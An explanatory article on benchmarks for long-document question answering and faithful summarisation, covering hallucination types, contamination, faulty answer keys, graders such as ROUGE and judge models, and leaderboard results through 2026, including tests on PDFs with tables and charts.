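# Benchmarks for long-document question answering and faithful summarisation, and what they show about newer language models

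## What these benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for long-document question answering and faithful summarisation are standard tests of how well a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses a text it is given. In document question answering, the model has to answer a question from one or more documents supplied with it. For example, a lawyer might ask about clause 14 of a contract. In faithful summarisation, the model has to shorten a document without adding anything the document doesn't support. Both tasks differ from a quiz, where the model answers from memory.

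Take an invented news item:

> The Harbour Museum in Lisbon will close for eight months from 3 March while builders replace its roof. The work will cost €2 million. The café, which has its own entrance, will stay open.

If the question is what visitors can still use in April, the right answer is the café. The paragraph doesn't mention April, so the reader has to work out that April falls within the closure and then use the last sentence. Someone who stopped after the first sentence might well give the wrong answer, "Nothing, the museum is shut". Some benchmarks also include questions that can't be answered from the document, such as how many people visited the museum last year, and the right response is to say that the document doesn't contain the answer.

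Now suppose three models each summarise the item, and that the item itself is accurate.

| Summary | Does the paragraph support all of it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The Harbour Museum will close for eight months for a new roof. | Yes | Yes |
| The Harbour Museum will close for eight weeks for a new roof. | No, it contradicts the length of the closure | No |
| The Harbour Museum, in the capital of Portugal, will close for eight months for a new roof. | No, it contains nothing about capitals | Yes |

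The middle column shows faithfulness, which is whether the document supports everything in the summary. The right-hand column shows factuality, which is whether the summary is true of the world. The summary that mentions Portugal is factual, but the document doesn't support it. A summary can also be faithful and false. This would happen if the reporter had misheard, the roof really cost €3 million, and the summary repeated the €2 million in the document. Faithfulness is easier to test because the grader needs only the document.

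"Eight weeks" and "the capital of Portugal" are both unsupported statements, usually called hallucinations, but few readers would mind them equally. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls errors like "eight weeks" intrinsic, because the summariser garbles material that is in the source. It calls additions from outside the source, like "the capital of Portugal", extrinsic. The vocabulary has never really settled, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists "faithfulness", "factual errors" and "factual consistency" among the terms in use. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contextual hallucinations, where a model departs from the text it was given, from parametric ones, which come from what it learned in training.

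Researchers also disagree about whether it is an error for a summary to add true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus in 2020 and favoured accepting true additions. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the added content was correct and argued that it can supply useful background. The argument for counting true additions as errors is practical, since someone who checks the summary against the document will not find them there and has to verify them elsewhere.

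All three summaries leave out the café and the cost, but omissions don't make a summary less faithful. A summary that said only "The museum has a café" would be perfectly faithful and nearly useless. So would a copy of the whole article, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) pointed out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* would trivially get top marks for consistency. A faithfulness score therefore needs to be paired with a check on whether the summary covers what matters.

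### How a model takes in a document

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including the document, the question and the model's response.

*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) tested models on whole scientific papers when the usual context window was 512 or 1,024 tokens, a page or two of print. The comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a window of 1 million tokens, about 750,000 words, even for the inexpensive Claude Haiku 5.5. Even when a document fits in the window, the model may not use all of it well. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* links to an article on why performance degrades with long contexts.

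The alternative to giving the model the whole document is retrieval, in which a search program picks out the passages that look most relevant to the question and the model reads only those. This takes less computation, and it is the only option when a collection is too large for any model's context window. But as Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, cutting a document into pieces can fragment the evidence. A search for passages about visiting the museum in April might return the sentence on the closure and miss the one about the café. The model would then give the wrong answer even though it read its passage correctly, so a score for a system with retrieval depends on both the search and the reading.

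A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, often in tokens that the user never sees. Graders normally score only the final answer.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of documents, prompts (the questions or instructions that go with them), an answer key, a grader and an averaged score. Any one of these can be flawed even if the others are sound, and the early reading tests contain examples of most of these flaws.

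In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) collected 1,567 books and film scripts, averaging around 60,000 tokens, and 46,765 questions with answers. The question writers saw only a plot summary from Wikipedia, which made the work affordable and kept them from taking questions from a single sentence of the book. No model of the time could process a whole novel, so the researchers cut each story into 200-word chunks and retrieved the ones most similar to the question. This barely helped, as the best system with retrieved chunks got about 14 points out of 100 on the word-overlap score they used, and a model given only the question got 13.

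NarrativeQA is a weaker test for later models because they may already know its stories. Most of the stories are famous, and Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) argued in *QuALITY* that the training data of large language models is full of discussion of them. A model may therefore know the plot of a classic without reading the text it is given. This is one form of contamination, the presence of test questions or their source documents in training data. Results labelled NarrativeQA can also come from a very different test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, used only the plot summaries, which average about 650 tokens, instead of the books.

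A question doesn't test reading comprehension if a model can answer it without reading the text. Pang and colleagues tried to avoid such questions. Their writers read an entire story or article, about 5,000 tokens on average, and then wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Other people tried each question with 45 seconds to skim or search the text. If most of them failed but readers without that time limit succeeded, the question went into a "hard" set, which makes up half of the 6,737 questions. Across all questions, readers without the time limit scored 93.5% and the best model scored 55.4%. However, a model that never saw the text scored 43.3%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the best model's score did not depend on reading.

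It is also doubtful that QuALITY requires understanding the whole text. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused some of the questions, found that a few extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most of them. Even for hard questions, QuALITY's own annotators judged a third or more of the text necessary in only 26% of their ratings. Pang and colleagues thought the whole text did matter, because their models did worse than people even when given excerpts selected using the correct answer.

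A benchmark's reference answers can be wrong, but they are the part that leaderboard readers are least likely to question. Dasigi and colleagues built Qasper, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. The question writers had read only the title and abstract of each paper, so they were asking about things they did not know, and about 10% of the questions had no answer in the paper. When the researchers checked 100 questions that had several reference answers each, they judged 75.8% of those answers correct. The errors affect scores less than this figure suggests, because the researchers scored each response against the reference it matched best, and 98% of the questions had at least one good reference. A wrong response can still earn credit if it matches a bad reference.

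Atasoy and colleagues also looked for wrong labels in two sets of news summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where two 2025 models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both disagreed with the human label. They sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one set and 55 of 63 in the other. They could see the models' explanations, which probably made them more likely to side with the models. Even after allowing generously for that, some of the errors that benchmarks attribute to models are mistakes in the benchmarks' own labels.

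### Word overlap as a grader

For years, the standard way to score summaries was ROUGE, a family of measures that compare a summary with one or more written by people. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) defines the simplest version, ROUGE-N, as the fraction of runs of N consecutive words in the human summary that also occur in the machine's. This can give sentences with different meanings the same score. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each contains one of the reference's three word pairs. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5.

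However, ROUGE-L can give a high score to a summary that a single wrong word makes false. Suppose the human summary of the museum item is "The museum will close for eight months". The false summary "The museum will close for eight weeks" matches six of the seven words and scores 0.86. "Roof repairs will shut it until November" is true to the item but shares only the word "will" with the human summary, so it scores 0.14. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to these scores counting every word equally, though a few words carry most of the meaning. In *GO FIGURE* (2020), a study of automatic scores, researchers swapped "decreased" for "increased" in a sentence about Scotland's renewable energy, and the ROUGE-L score did not change.

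Wang and colleagues proposed a different check, in which one model writes questions about a summary and another answers them twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score reflects how far the two sets of answers agree. On news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, its correlation with human judgements was 0.55, against 0.18 for ROUGE-2, but on BBC stories it was only 0.17. Most later graders are either detectors, which are models trained to decide whether a source supports a text, or judge models, which are general language models instructed to mark a response. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that appending random sentences from the source to unfaithful summaries often raised such graders' scores as much as a real correction did.

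*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that researchers were still using ROUGE to decide which short answers to factual questions were wrong. In a sample of 200 answers, human readers agreed with 40% of ROUGE's judgements that an answer was wrong, compared with 74% of a judge model's. The sample focused on cases where the two graders disagreed, so the gap would be narrower on ordinary answers.

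What an average score means also depends on the grading method. A score of 60 on Qasper would roughly match the people who wrote the answer key, who got 60.9 when the researchers marked them against one another on F1, a measure of shared words. People reached 57 on NarrativeQA by ROUGE-L, but a 60 on QuALITY would be very poor. An average can also hide the kinds of mistakes behind it. A hallucination rate, the share of summaries with any unsupported statement, counts "eight weeks" and "the capital of Portugal" as one failure each.

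### Unsupported content in 2020

Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles from a public collection that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by its journalist, and collected summaries of the same articles from four systems. Three trained annotators marked any words in each summary that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. By this fairly cautious rule, between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained unsupported content.

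In one news summarisation dataset, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained details that the article did not support. Each summary is the article's own opening sentence, which the dataset's builders removed from the article. A first name or date that appeared only in that sentence is therefore missing from the remaining text, even though the journalist did not invent it. Training on such pairs teaches a system to add details that are not in the article, whether or not they are true.

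The systems' overall rate looks no worse than the BBC journalists', but between 17% and 20% of the systems' summaries misrepresented material in the article, against 7.4% of the journalists'. Annotators also checked the systems' summaries with Wikipedia and Google, and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. (The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.) One system, given an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, reported the election of a UKIP leader called Nigel Goldsmith. Cao and colleagues' more favourable finding a year later may come partly from judging each name or entity separately, whereas in this study one false detail made the whole sentence count as wrong. ROUGE scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' verdicts on faithfulness, at 0.2 or less.

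None of these figures describes a current model. NarrativeQA and QuALITY are still used as small research tests; Back and colleagues used both in 2026 to study a way of storing documents in a model's weights. Newer tests have replaced them for comparing leading models. Some ask questions about texts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, or about PDFs with answers in tables and charts. Leaderboards for summaries use a detector to count unsupported statements, and other tests use judge models to grade long answers that must rely only on a supplied document. For summaries of whole books, researchers also count omissions.

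## Answering questions about long texts

Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a context window of a million tokens in early 2024, and other developers soon followed. The usual check of whether a model could use the text in such a long window was a needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text about something else (the haystack) and asks a question that the sentence answers. Greg Kamradt published the best-known version in 2023, with essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. Such tests are easy to run at any length because nobody has to read the haystack to know the right answer.

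Models soon answered nearly all needle-in-a-haystack questions correctly. By the end of 2024, *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) was citing perfect scores as a sign that these questions had become easy.

A model can get a perfect score just by matching words, though. Suppose someone hides the last sentence of the museum item, which says that the café will stay open, in a thousand pages about beekeeping. The question "What will stay open?" repeats three words of that sentence, and nothing else in the text resembles it. Matching words would not answer the earlier question about what visitors can still use in April.

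### The same question in a longer text

Falling scores on longer documents are hard to interpret because longer documents tend to come with harder questions. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), by Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber, changed only the amount of text around a fixed question and the passage that answers it. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it stands to gain if customers believe that models do badly when given all the text at once, but it published its code so that others can repeat the experiments.

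One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The researchers wrote eight answers ("needles"), some in nearly the same words as the question and others more loosely worded, and checked that the surrounding text contained no other answer. They then tried each needle at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths. In short texts, the better models found even the loosely worded needles, so the needles can't have been too hard in themselves. Scores fell as the text grew, and fell faster for the loosely worded needles. The position of the needle made no notable difference.

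NoLiMa, another needle test that Chroma discusses, relies less on words shared between the question and the needle. For example, a model must say which character has been to Helsinki when the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum. Models do much worse on such questions as the text gets longer. However, 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge like this. A wrong answer might therefore mean that the model missed the needle or that it lacked the knowledge, an ambiguity that Chroma's needles avoid.

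Real documents also contain many passages that almost answer the question. A lease, for example, might set one notice period for the tenant and another for the landlord. Chroma imitated this by adding distractors, such as a sentence about the best tip from a college professor when the question asked about a classmate. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, whereas OpenAI's models more often gave a confident wrong one. An accuracy score counts both as failures, but a lawyer checking a notice period would much rather get no answer than a wrong one.

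All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the haystack's sentences than when they left the original text intact. This is odd, because a stray sentence should, if anything, stand out more in a coherent essay. They suggest that a text's structure may affect how a model distributes its attention, but they did not test this.

The most realistic of the experiments used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. Models answered 306 questions given either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better with only the relevant parts. Letting models reason before answering raised scores in both conditions but did not close the gap. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 was given the whole history and asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings.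 It wrongly replied that the history did not include the dates.

This comparison overstates how well retrieval works, because people who knew the answers had marked the relevant parts, an advantage a search program doesn't have. Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test in 2024. They cut each text into 512-token chunks and gave the models only those most similar to the question, varying the number from 4 to 256. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 4.1 points higher with about 32,000 tokens of selected chunks than with the full text. GPT-4o's best score with chunks, at 128,000 tokens, was 0.6 points below its full-text score. Retrieval therefore helped only Qwen, which handled long inputs worse than GPT-4o did.

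### LongBench v2

Bai and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer just by finding the right sentence. They recruited 97 people who held or were studying for degrees at top universities. Each person uploaded documents they had read or used and wrote a question with four options. The guidelines ruled out trick questions and questions that required only a simple look-up, counting many items or much specialist knowledge.

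The benchmark has 503 questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000. Of these, 300 are about ordinary documents, such as novels, financial reports, legal documents and research papers. The rest cover long chats, code, large tables and tasks such as translating from an unfamiliar language using a vocabulary book.

If GPT-4o mini and two small models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI all answered a question correctly, its writer had to make it harder. Once a question passed this test, one of 24 expert reviewers opened the files and tried to answer it. Reviewers could use a search function. The question went back to the writer if the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, or judged the official answer wrong or debatable after seeing the evidence for it. Writers earned 100 yuan for each accepted question, plus up to 50 yuan for a long text and another 50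 for a hard question.

Finally, the authors checked 70 of the questions and found two that were not completely correct, so they estimated an error rate of about 3%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

The human score of 53.7% comes from the reviewers' own answers. It is much lower than the 93.5% that readers reached on QuALITY, probably mainly because the reviewers spent less time reading. They could give up after 15 minutes, while the median text would take about three and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Sending back easy questions also lowered the human score, but by a few points at most, since reviewers rejected only 7% of submissions as too easy. On questions about several academic texts at once, reviewers scored 22%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scores above 53.7% therefore does better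 than experts searching the text in a hurry, but may still do worse than someone who spends several hours reading it.

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 50.1% when it answered directly, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%. Lucky guesses can account for part of these scores, since a model that knew 44% of the answers and picked at random for the rest would score about 58%.

Part of a model's score also doesn't depend on reading the text. GPT-4o answered 33.1% of the questions correctly without seeing the texts. On questions about a single document, it scored 40.0% without the document and 48.6% with it, a difference of 8.6 points. Bai and colleagues suspect that models had seen some of the novels and other documents in training. Wrong options that are easy to rule out would also raise scores without the text.

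The same researchers keep a leaderboard for *LongBench v2* that includes later models. The scores below, in per cent, are for models that reasoned before answering.

| | Released | All questions | Up to 32,000 words | 32,000 to 128,000 words | Over 128,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, 15 minutes | – | 53.7 | 47.2 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 51.2 | 53.9 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
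| o1-preview | September 2024 | 57.7 | 62.6 | 53.5 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 58.3 | 62.2 | 54.4 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 62.1 | 68.3 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 59.9 | 58.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score, 5.6 points above o1-preview, or 28 more correct answers. The newest models on the leaderboard date from July 2025, so it doesn't include any models from 2026. In mid-2025 the test was far from saturated, even allowing for some errors in the answer key.

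The scores for different text lengths don't clearly show how length affects performance. Models don't consistently do worse on longer texts, and Bai and colleagues attribute this to the mix of tasks, which differs from one length to the next. They recommend comparing models with each other within a column. The last column covers texts over 128,000 words, none of which fit in o1-preview's context window of 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words. The researchers cut out the middle of any text that was too long, and o1-preview still got 58.1% of those questions right, so many of them evidently didn't require the whole text. The Gemini results don't clearly show that seeing more of the text helps, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have a window of a million tokens, but on the longest texts Pro did far better than o1-preview and Flash did worse.

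### LongBench Pro

Bai's team spent more than two months and 100,000 yuan collecting 503 questions. In *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to produce more questions at lower cost by having models write the first drafts. They gathered English and Chinese documents from the public internet and had five of 2025's leading models draft questions about them. Each draft came with a reference answer, a reason for the question's design and a worked solution. Human annotators then checked the drafts and kept the best one for each document, editing it if necessary. If none was good enough, they moved on to the next document.

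The researchers also used models to check the reference answers. Many questions ask for a list, such as every passage that contradicts another, and a person working through a very long document will probably miss some items. Two annotators therefore looked through answers from five models for anything the reference answers lacked. In an audit of 300 questions, 97.3% of the reference answers were entirely correct.

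The finished test has 1,500 questions, 250 at each of six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. They cover 25 kinds of task, including putting events in order, matching citations to statements and finding spelling mistakes. Most tasks give partial credit, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of the answers were fully correct.

Chen and colleagues tested 46 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 73.4 points out of 100, followed by GPT-5 with 72.6, Claude Sonnet 4 with 69.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 67.8. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 49.4. The top four all helped to draft the questions, as did one other model, Qwen3-235B Thinking, which came sixth. These models may have ranked highly because they are the strongest in the group, but the results can't rule out that a model has an advantage on the sort of questions it writes itself.

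The researchers also argue that models can usefully handle less text than their developers advertise. Their main example is MiniMax-Text-01, from the Chinese company MiniMax, which has an advertised window of 4 million tokens but scored only 45.0. They write that it falls behind most models with windows of 128,000 tokens, but in their own results only 9 of the 25 models with such windows beat it. A low overall score is also weak evidence about length in particular, since a model can be bad at the tasks whatever the length of the text. On LongBench v2 the same model scored 56.5%, ahead of GPT-4o.

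The scores at each length are better evidence. Most of the leading models did worse as the documents grew. For models with smaller context windows, part of this decline comes from missing text, because Chen's team, like Bai's, cut the middle out of documents that didn't fit. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely declined, from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. Chroma's experiments test the effect of length more sensitively, because they used the same question each time, while Chen's team used different documents and questions at each length. But a loss of under three points suggests that, for this model at least, length had become a minor difficulty on realistic tasks by the end of 2025.

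A bigger difficulty was combining information from across a document. Chen and colleagues labelled each task by whether it depends on one part of the text or on the whole, and the main models scored 7 to 11 points lower on the second kind. In the museum example, a question about the cost of the roof is the first kind, and a question about which facts bear on a visit in April is the second. The comparison is rough because different tasks have different scoring rules. Summaries are an extreme case because half of their score is ROUGE-L, which can be low for a good summary because of its choice of words.

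Reasoning made a large difference to some models. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 56.1 to 69.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 51.7 to 67.8. Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model that was not trained to reason in this way, gained only 0.6 points when prompted to think step by step. Models seem to need training in reasoning before it helps them much with long documents.

The gains were smaller on the hardest questions, which Chen and colleagues class as "extreme". Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 15.4 points on easy questions and 4.1 on extreme ones. The researchers take low scores on the extreme questions as a sign of how much models can still improve. However, they defined an extreme question as one that at most one of five top models answered correctly, so low scores for those five, which include Claude Sonnet 4, follow from the definition. Later models'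 scores on the same questions would be a better measure of the remaining difficulty.

### AA-LCR and its revision

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks commercial models, released AA-LCR (long context reasoning) in August 2025. The test has 100 questions about 30 sets of documents, each about 100,000 tokens long. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), models have to work out every answer from more than one document. For one question, the model gets the second-quarter 2023 results of two data-centre companies, Equinix and Digital Realty, and has to say how much more profit the more profitable one made. The questions are not multiple choice, so guessing rarely works. Nearly two thirds of them are about company documents, so the test focuses more on financial reports than its name suggests.

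Undergraduates from various disciplines wrote the questions. They could test them on three weaker models, including GPT-4o mini, and had to make them hard enough for those models to fail. Artificial Analysis did not give the writers access to the leading models, to avoid biasing the questions against any one of them. Human testers with the same documents typically got 40 to 60% of the questions right on their first attempt, and every question was answered correctly by at least one tester. OpenAI's o3 scored highest among models, at 69.3%, already above most people's first attempts.

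The testers largely agreed with the official answers after seeing them, and Artificial Analysis took this as confirmation that the questions were sound. This is weak confirmation because the testers had just been shown the answers. A year later, the company changed 16 of the 100 answer keys, and its September 2026 announcement mentioned both errors and ambiguities (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Some of the faults are easy to spot. For example, two questions identify the same quarter by its net income of $0.19 a share and ask how revenue changed from the quarter before, but one published version of the key gives a fall of 1.53% for one and a rise of 8.57% for the other.

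The grader can't detect such mistakes because it isn't given the documents. It is a language model that receives the question, the official answer and the response, and judges whether the response is consistent with the official answer.

The revised test, version 1.1, also has a new system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the grader how to mark. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced the grader, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The company changed the answer keys, the instructions and the grader between the two versions, and it warns on its methodology page that their scores are not directly comparable.

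In November 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* leaderboard, with 88.7% at its highest reasoning setting. That is 19.4 points above o3's 69.3% from 15 months earlier, but o3's score is from the original version of the benchmark. Kimi K3 also has a score on that version, because it came out on July 16, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, before the grader and answer keys changed. Moonshot's description of the model, reproduced by SemiAnalysis, lists 74.7% at the same setting. IntuitionLabs notes that Moonshot credits this figure to Artificial Analysis, so it isn't the developer's own measurement.

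| Model | Version of the test | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Original | 69.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 74.7% | 5.4 points, with a newer model |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 88.7% | 14.0 points, with the same model |

Nearly three quarters of the apparent rise appeared when the same model took a changed version of the test. The 5.4-point gap between o3 and Kimi K3 is the better estimate of progress, though on 100 questions it could be partly luck. Other strong 2026 models scored similarly on the original version. IntuitionLabs lists 74.3% for GPT-5.5 and 70.0% for Claude Fable 5.

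The original version probably understates the progress somewhat, though, because its faulty keys lowered every good model's score. If all 16 of those questions were impossible to get right under the old key, the highest possible score was 84%. Kimi K3's 74.7% would then be 89% of what was available, almost exactly its score on version 1.1, and o3 would have reached about 82% by the same reasoning. The real improvement would therefore be between six and seven points. This is only a rough check, since some of the 16 keys may have been ambiguous rather than wrong, and the new grader and its instructions must have changed some marks too.

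These figures can't be used to separate the effect of the keys from that of the grader. Artificial Analysis reported that the change of grader in August moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, but that index is an average over many tests. AA-LCR made up 5% of the index from September. At that weight, even a 14-point jump on AA-LCR would move the index by only 0.7 points.

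Anyone can download the questions with their answers, so a model could have been trained on them, though there is no evidence that Kimi K3 was. Artificial Analysis has been moving towards private tests to make its index harder to game, and in September it doubled their share of the index to 40%.

Version 1.1 of AA-LCR now does little to separate the leading models. In November, Step 5 Preview (88.3%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (86.3%) ranked behind Kimi K3, and the gap between first and third place was two or three questions. Artificial Analysis dropped AA-LCR from version 5.0 of its index, released in October 2026.

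The company has kept some harder tests of the same skill. One of them, MLCR-AA, uses synthetic medical records of roughly 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, which are shorter than AA-LCR's texts, but its grading is stricter. Three judge models read each response, and it passes only if most of them find that it answers every part of the question and most find no claim that contradicts the record. A response that gets the main point right can therefore still fail because of an invented detail. The index itself still includes GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents in which some of the evidence is in tables and charts.

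## Answering questions about PDFs with tables and figures

The tests described so far mostly give models plain text. Lawyers, accountants and engineers more often work with PDFs, which contain tables, charts, footnotes and scanned pages. Answering a question about one of these PDFs takes several steps.

Suppose the Harbour Museum publishes a 60-page annual report as a PDF, and someone asks how many fewer people visited this April than last April. Software first has to convert the file into text or page images. A search program may then pick out the page with the visitor figures, or the model may get the whole report. The model has to read the right row and column of the table. If last year's figures are in an appendix, it needs that page too. It then has to subtract one number from the other. If any of these steps fails, the answer will probably be wrong, and an accuracy score doesn't show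 which step failed.

### MMLongBench-Doc

Yubo Ma and colleagues released MMLongBench-Doc, a widely used test of this kind, in 2024, with 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs. According to *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026), the documents average 47.5 pages and just over 21,000 tokens of text. That is about 2% of a million-token context window, so the amount of text doesn't make the test hard for current models. Of the questions, 45.7% depend on a single page, 33.7% depend on several pages, and 20.6% have no answer in the document.

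*DocTrace* (Xiang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists an accuracy of 42.8% for GPT-4o and 45.6% for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. The 44.9% often quoted for GPT-4o comes from the same test but a different scoring formula. The paper's own system has the highest score in the comparison, 52.9%. It uses small, low-resolution images to choose pages, extracts the text and tables from those pages at full resolution, and then builds a diagram that links each piece of evidence to the conclusion it supports. It runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba that scores 38.5% by itself.

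The ten-point rise from GPT-4o to DocTrace is weak evidence about general models, because Xiang and colleagues trained DocTrace on the same types of question as the benchmark's, including two kinds of unanswerable question, and did not compare it with any leading model from 2026. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) has since corrected 106 faulty entries in the benchmark's answer key, and scores on the corrected version are not comparable with these.

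A fifth of the questions have no answer, so a score also depends on how readily a model declines to answer. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tests this with Qwen3-VL-8B. The model received the right pages for answerable questions and three retrieved pages for unanswerable ones, and only the instructions varied.

| Instructions | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused |
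|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 52.5% | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| Say "Not answerable" if the evidence is missing | 41.4% | 27.7% | 74.6% |
| Reason first, then answer or say "Not answerable" | 53.0% | 19.9% | 85.5% |

Weighted by the benchmark's mix of questions, these results give overall scores of about 51%, 48% and 60%. Changing the instructions can therefore shift the same model's score by almost as much as the gap between GPT-4o and DocTrace. The effect varies by model. Google's Gemma 3 also refused many more answerable questions when told it could refuse, but reasoning before answering recovered only 1.1 points of accuracy on such questions.

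### Text or images

The same researchers tested the first step, turning pages into input, by giving Qwen3-VL-8B the right pages in four forms. The model didn't have to search for them, so differences between the rows come from the form of the input. The figures show percentage accuracy on answerable questions.

| Form of the pages | All questions | Answer in a table | Answer in a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
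| Text stored in the PDF | 31.9 | 40.6 | 18.5 |
| Text from a program that also recovers the layout | 38.8 | 48.4 | 19.1 |
| Page images | 45.6 | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| Layout text and page images | 52.5 | 48.4 | 45.5 |

Charts are nearly unreadable as text because the conversion loses the heights of bars and the colours of lines. But the model read numbers in tables more accurately from text than from an image, and adding the image to the text didn't help. Sharper images raised accuracy on tables by 17.1 points when the model had only images, but made no difference when it also had the text.

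A benchmark score for PDFs depends partly on the software that prepared the pages. Two testers who use the same questions and model can get different results if one gives the model text and the other gives it images.

### Missing pages and extra pages

Some of the same experiments show how much a model's score drops when the search step misses a page. On questions that need several pages, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 39.2% when it had all of them. Removing one page cut this to between 16% and 19%, and it made little difference whether the search program had ranked that page highest or lowest.

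Supplying too many pages also lowered accuracy, though by less. When the researchers kept all the necessary pages and added up to 18 others that looked relevant, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 43.2%, with the largest drop after the first three. Chroma found that distractors had the same effect in plain text. Many individual answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so two settings with similar average scores could get different questions right.

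Larger models still did worse on questions that require evidence from several places than on questions that require it from only one. Across versions of Qwen3-VL from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), accuracy rose from 51.0% to 74.4% on questions with one source of evidence and from 29.0% to 49.9% on questions with several. The gap stayed between about 22 and 25 points, and the researchers conclude that making a model larger doesn't remove the difficulty of combining evidence.

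Compounding errors may be a simpler explanation for most of that gap. If a model reads one fact correctly 74.4% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read two facts correctly about 55% of the time, only slightly above the 49.9% that the largest version scored. If this explanation is right, models that read single facts more reliably should also do better on combined questions. However, the models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026, and today's leading models may fail in other ways.

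### Finding the page and reading it

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a team mostly at Oracle, tested newer models. People wrote its 15,000 questions about 5,859 PDFs and marked the pages and the tables, charts or passages that support each answer. A third of the questions concern charts in single-page documents, and the rest concern tables and complicated layouts in documents that average 102 pages. The marked pages make up a median of 1.7% of a document.

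The researchers gave nine models 1,452 of the questions in four ways: without the document, with only the marked pages, with the three pages that a search program ranked highest, and with every page. A judge model compared each response with the reference answer and gave half a mark to partly correct ones. The table lists six of the nine models, with scores in per cent.

| Model | No document | Right pages | Three retrieved pages | Every page |
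|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |

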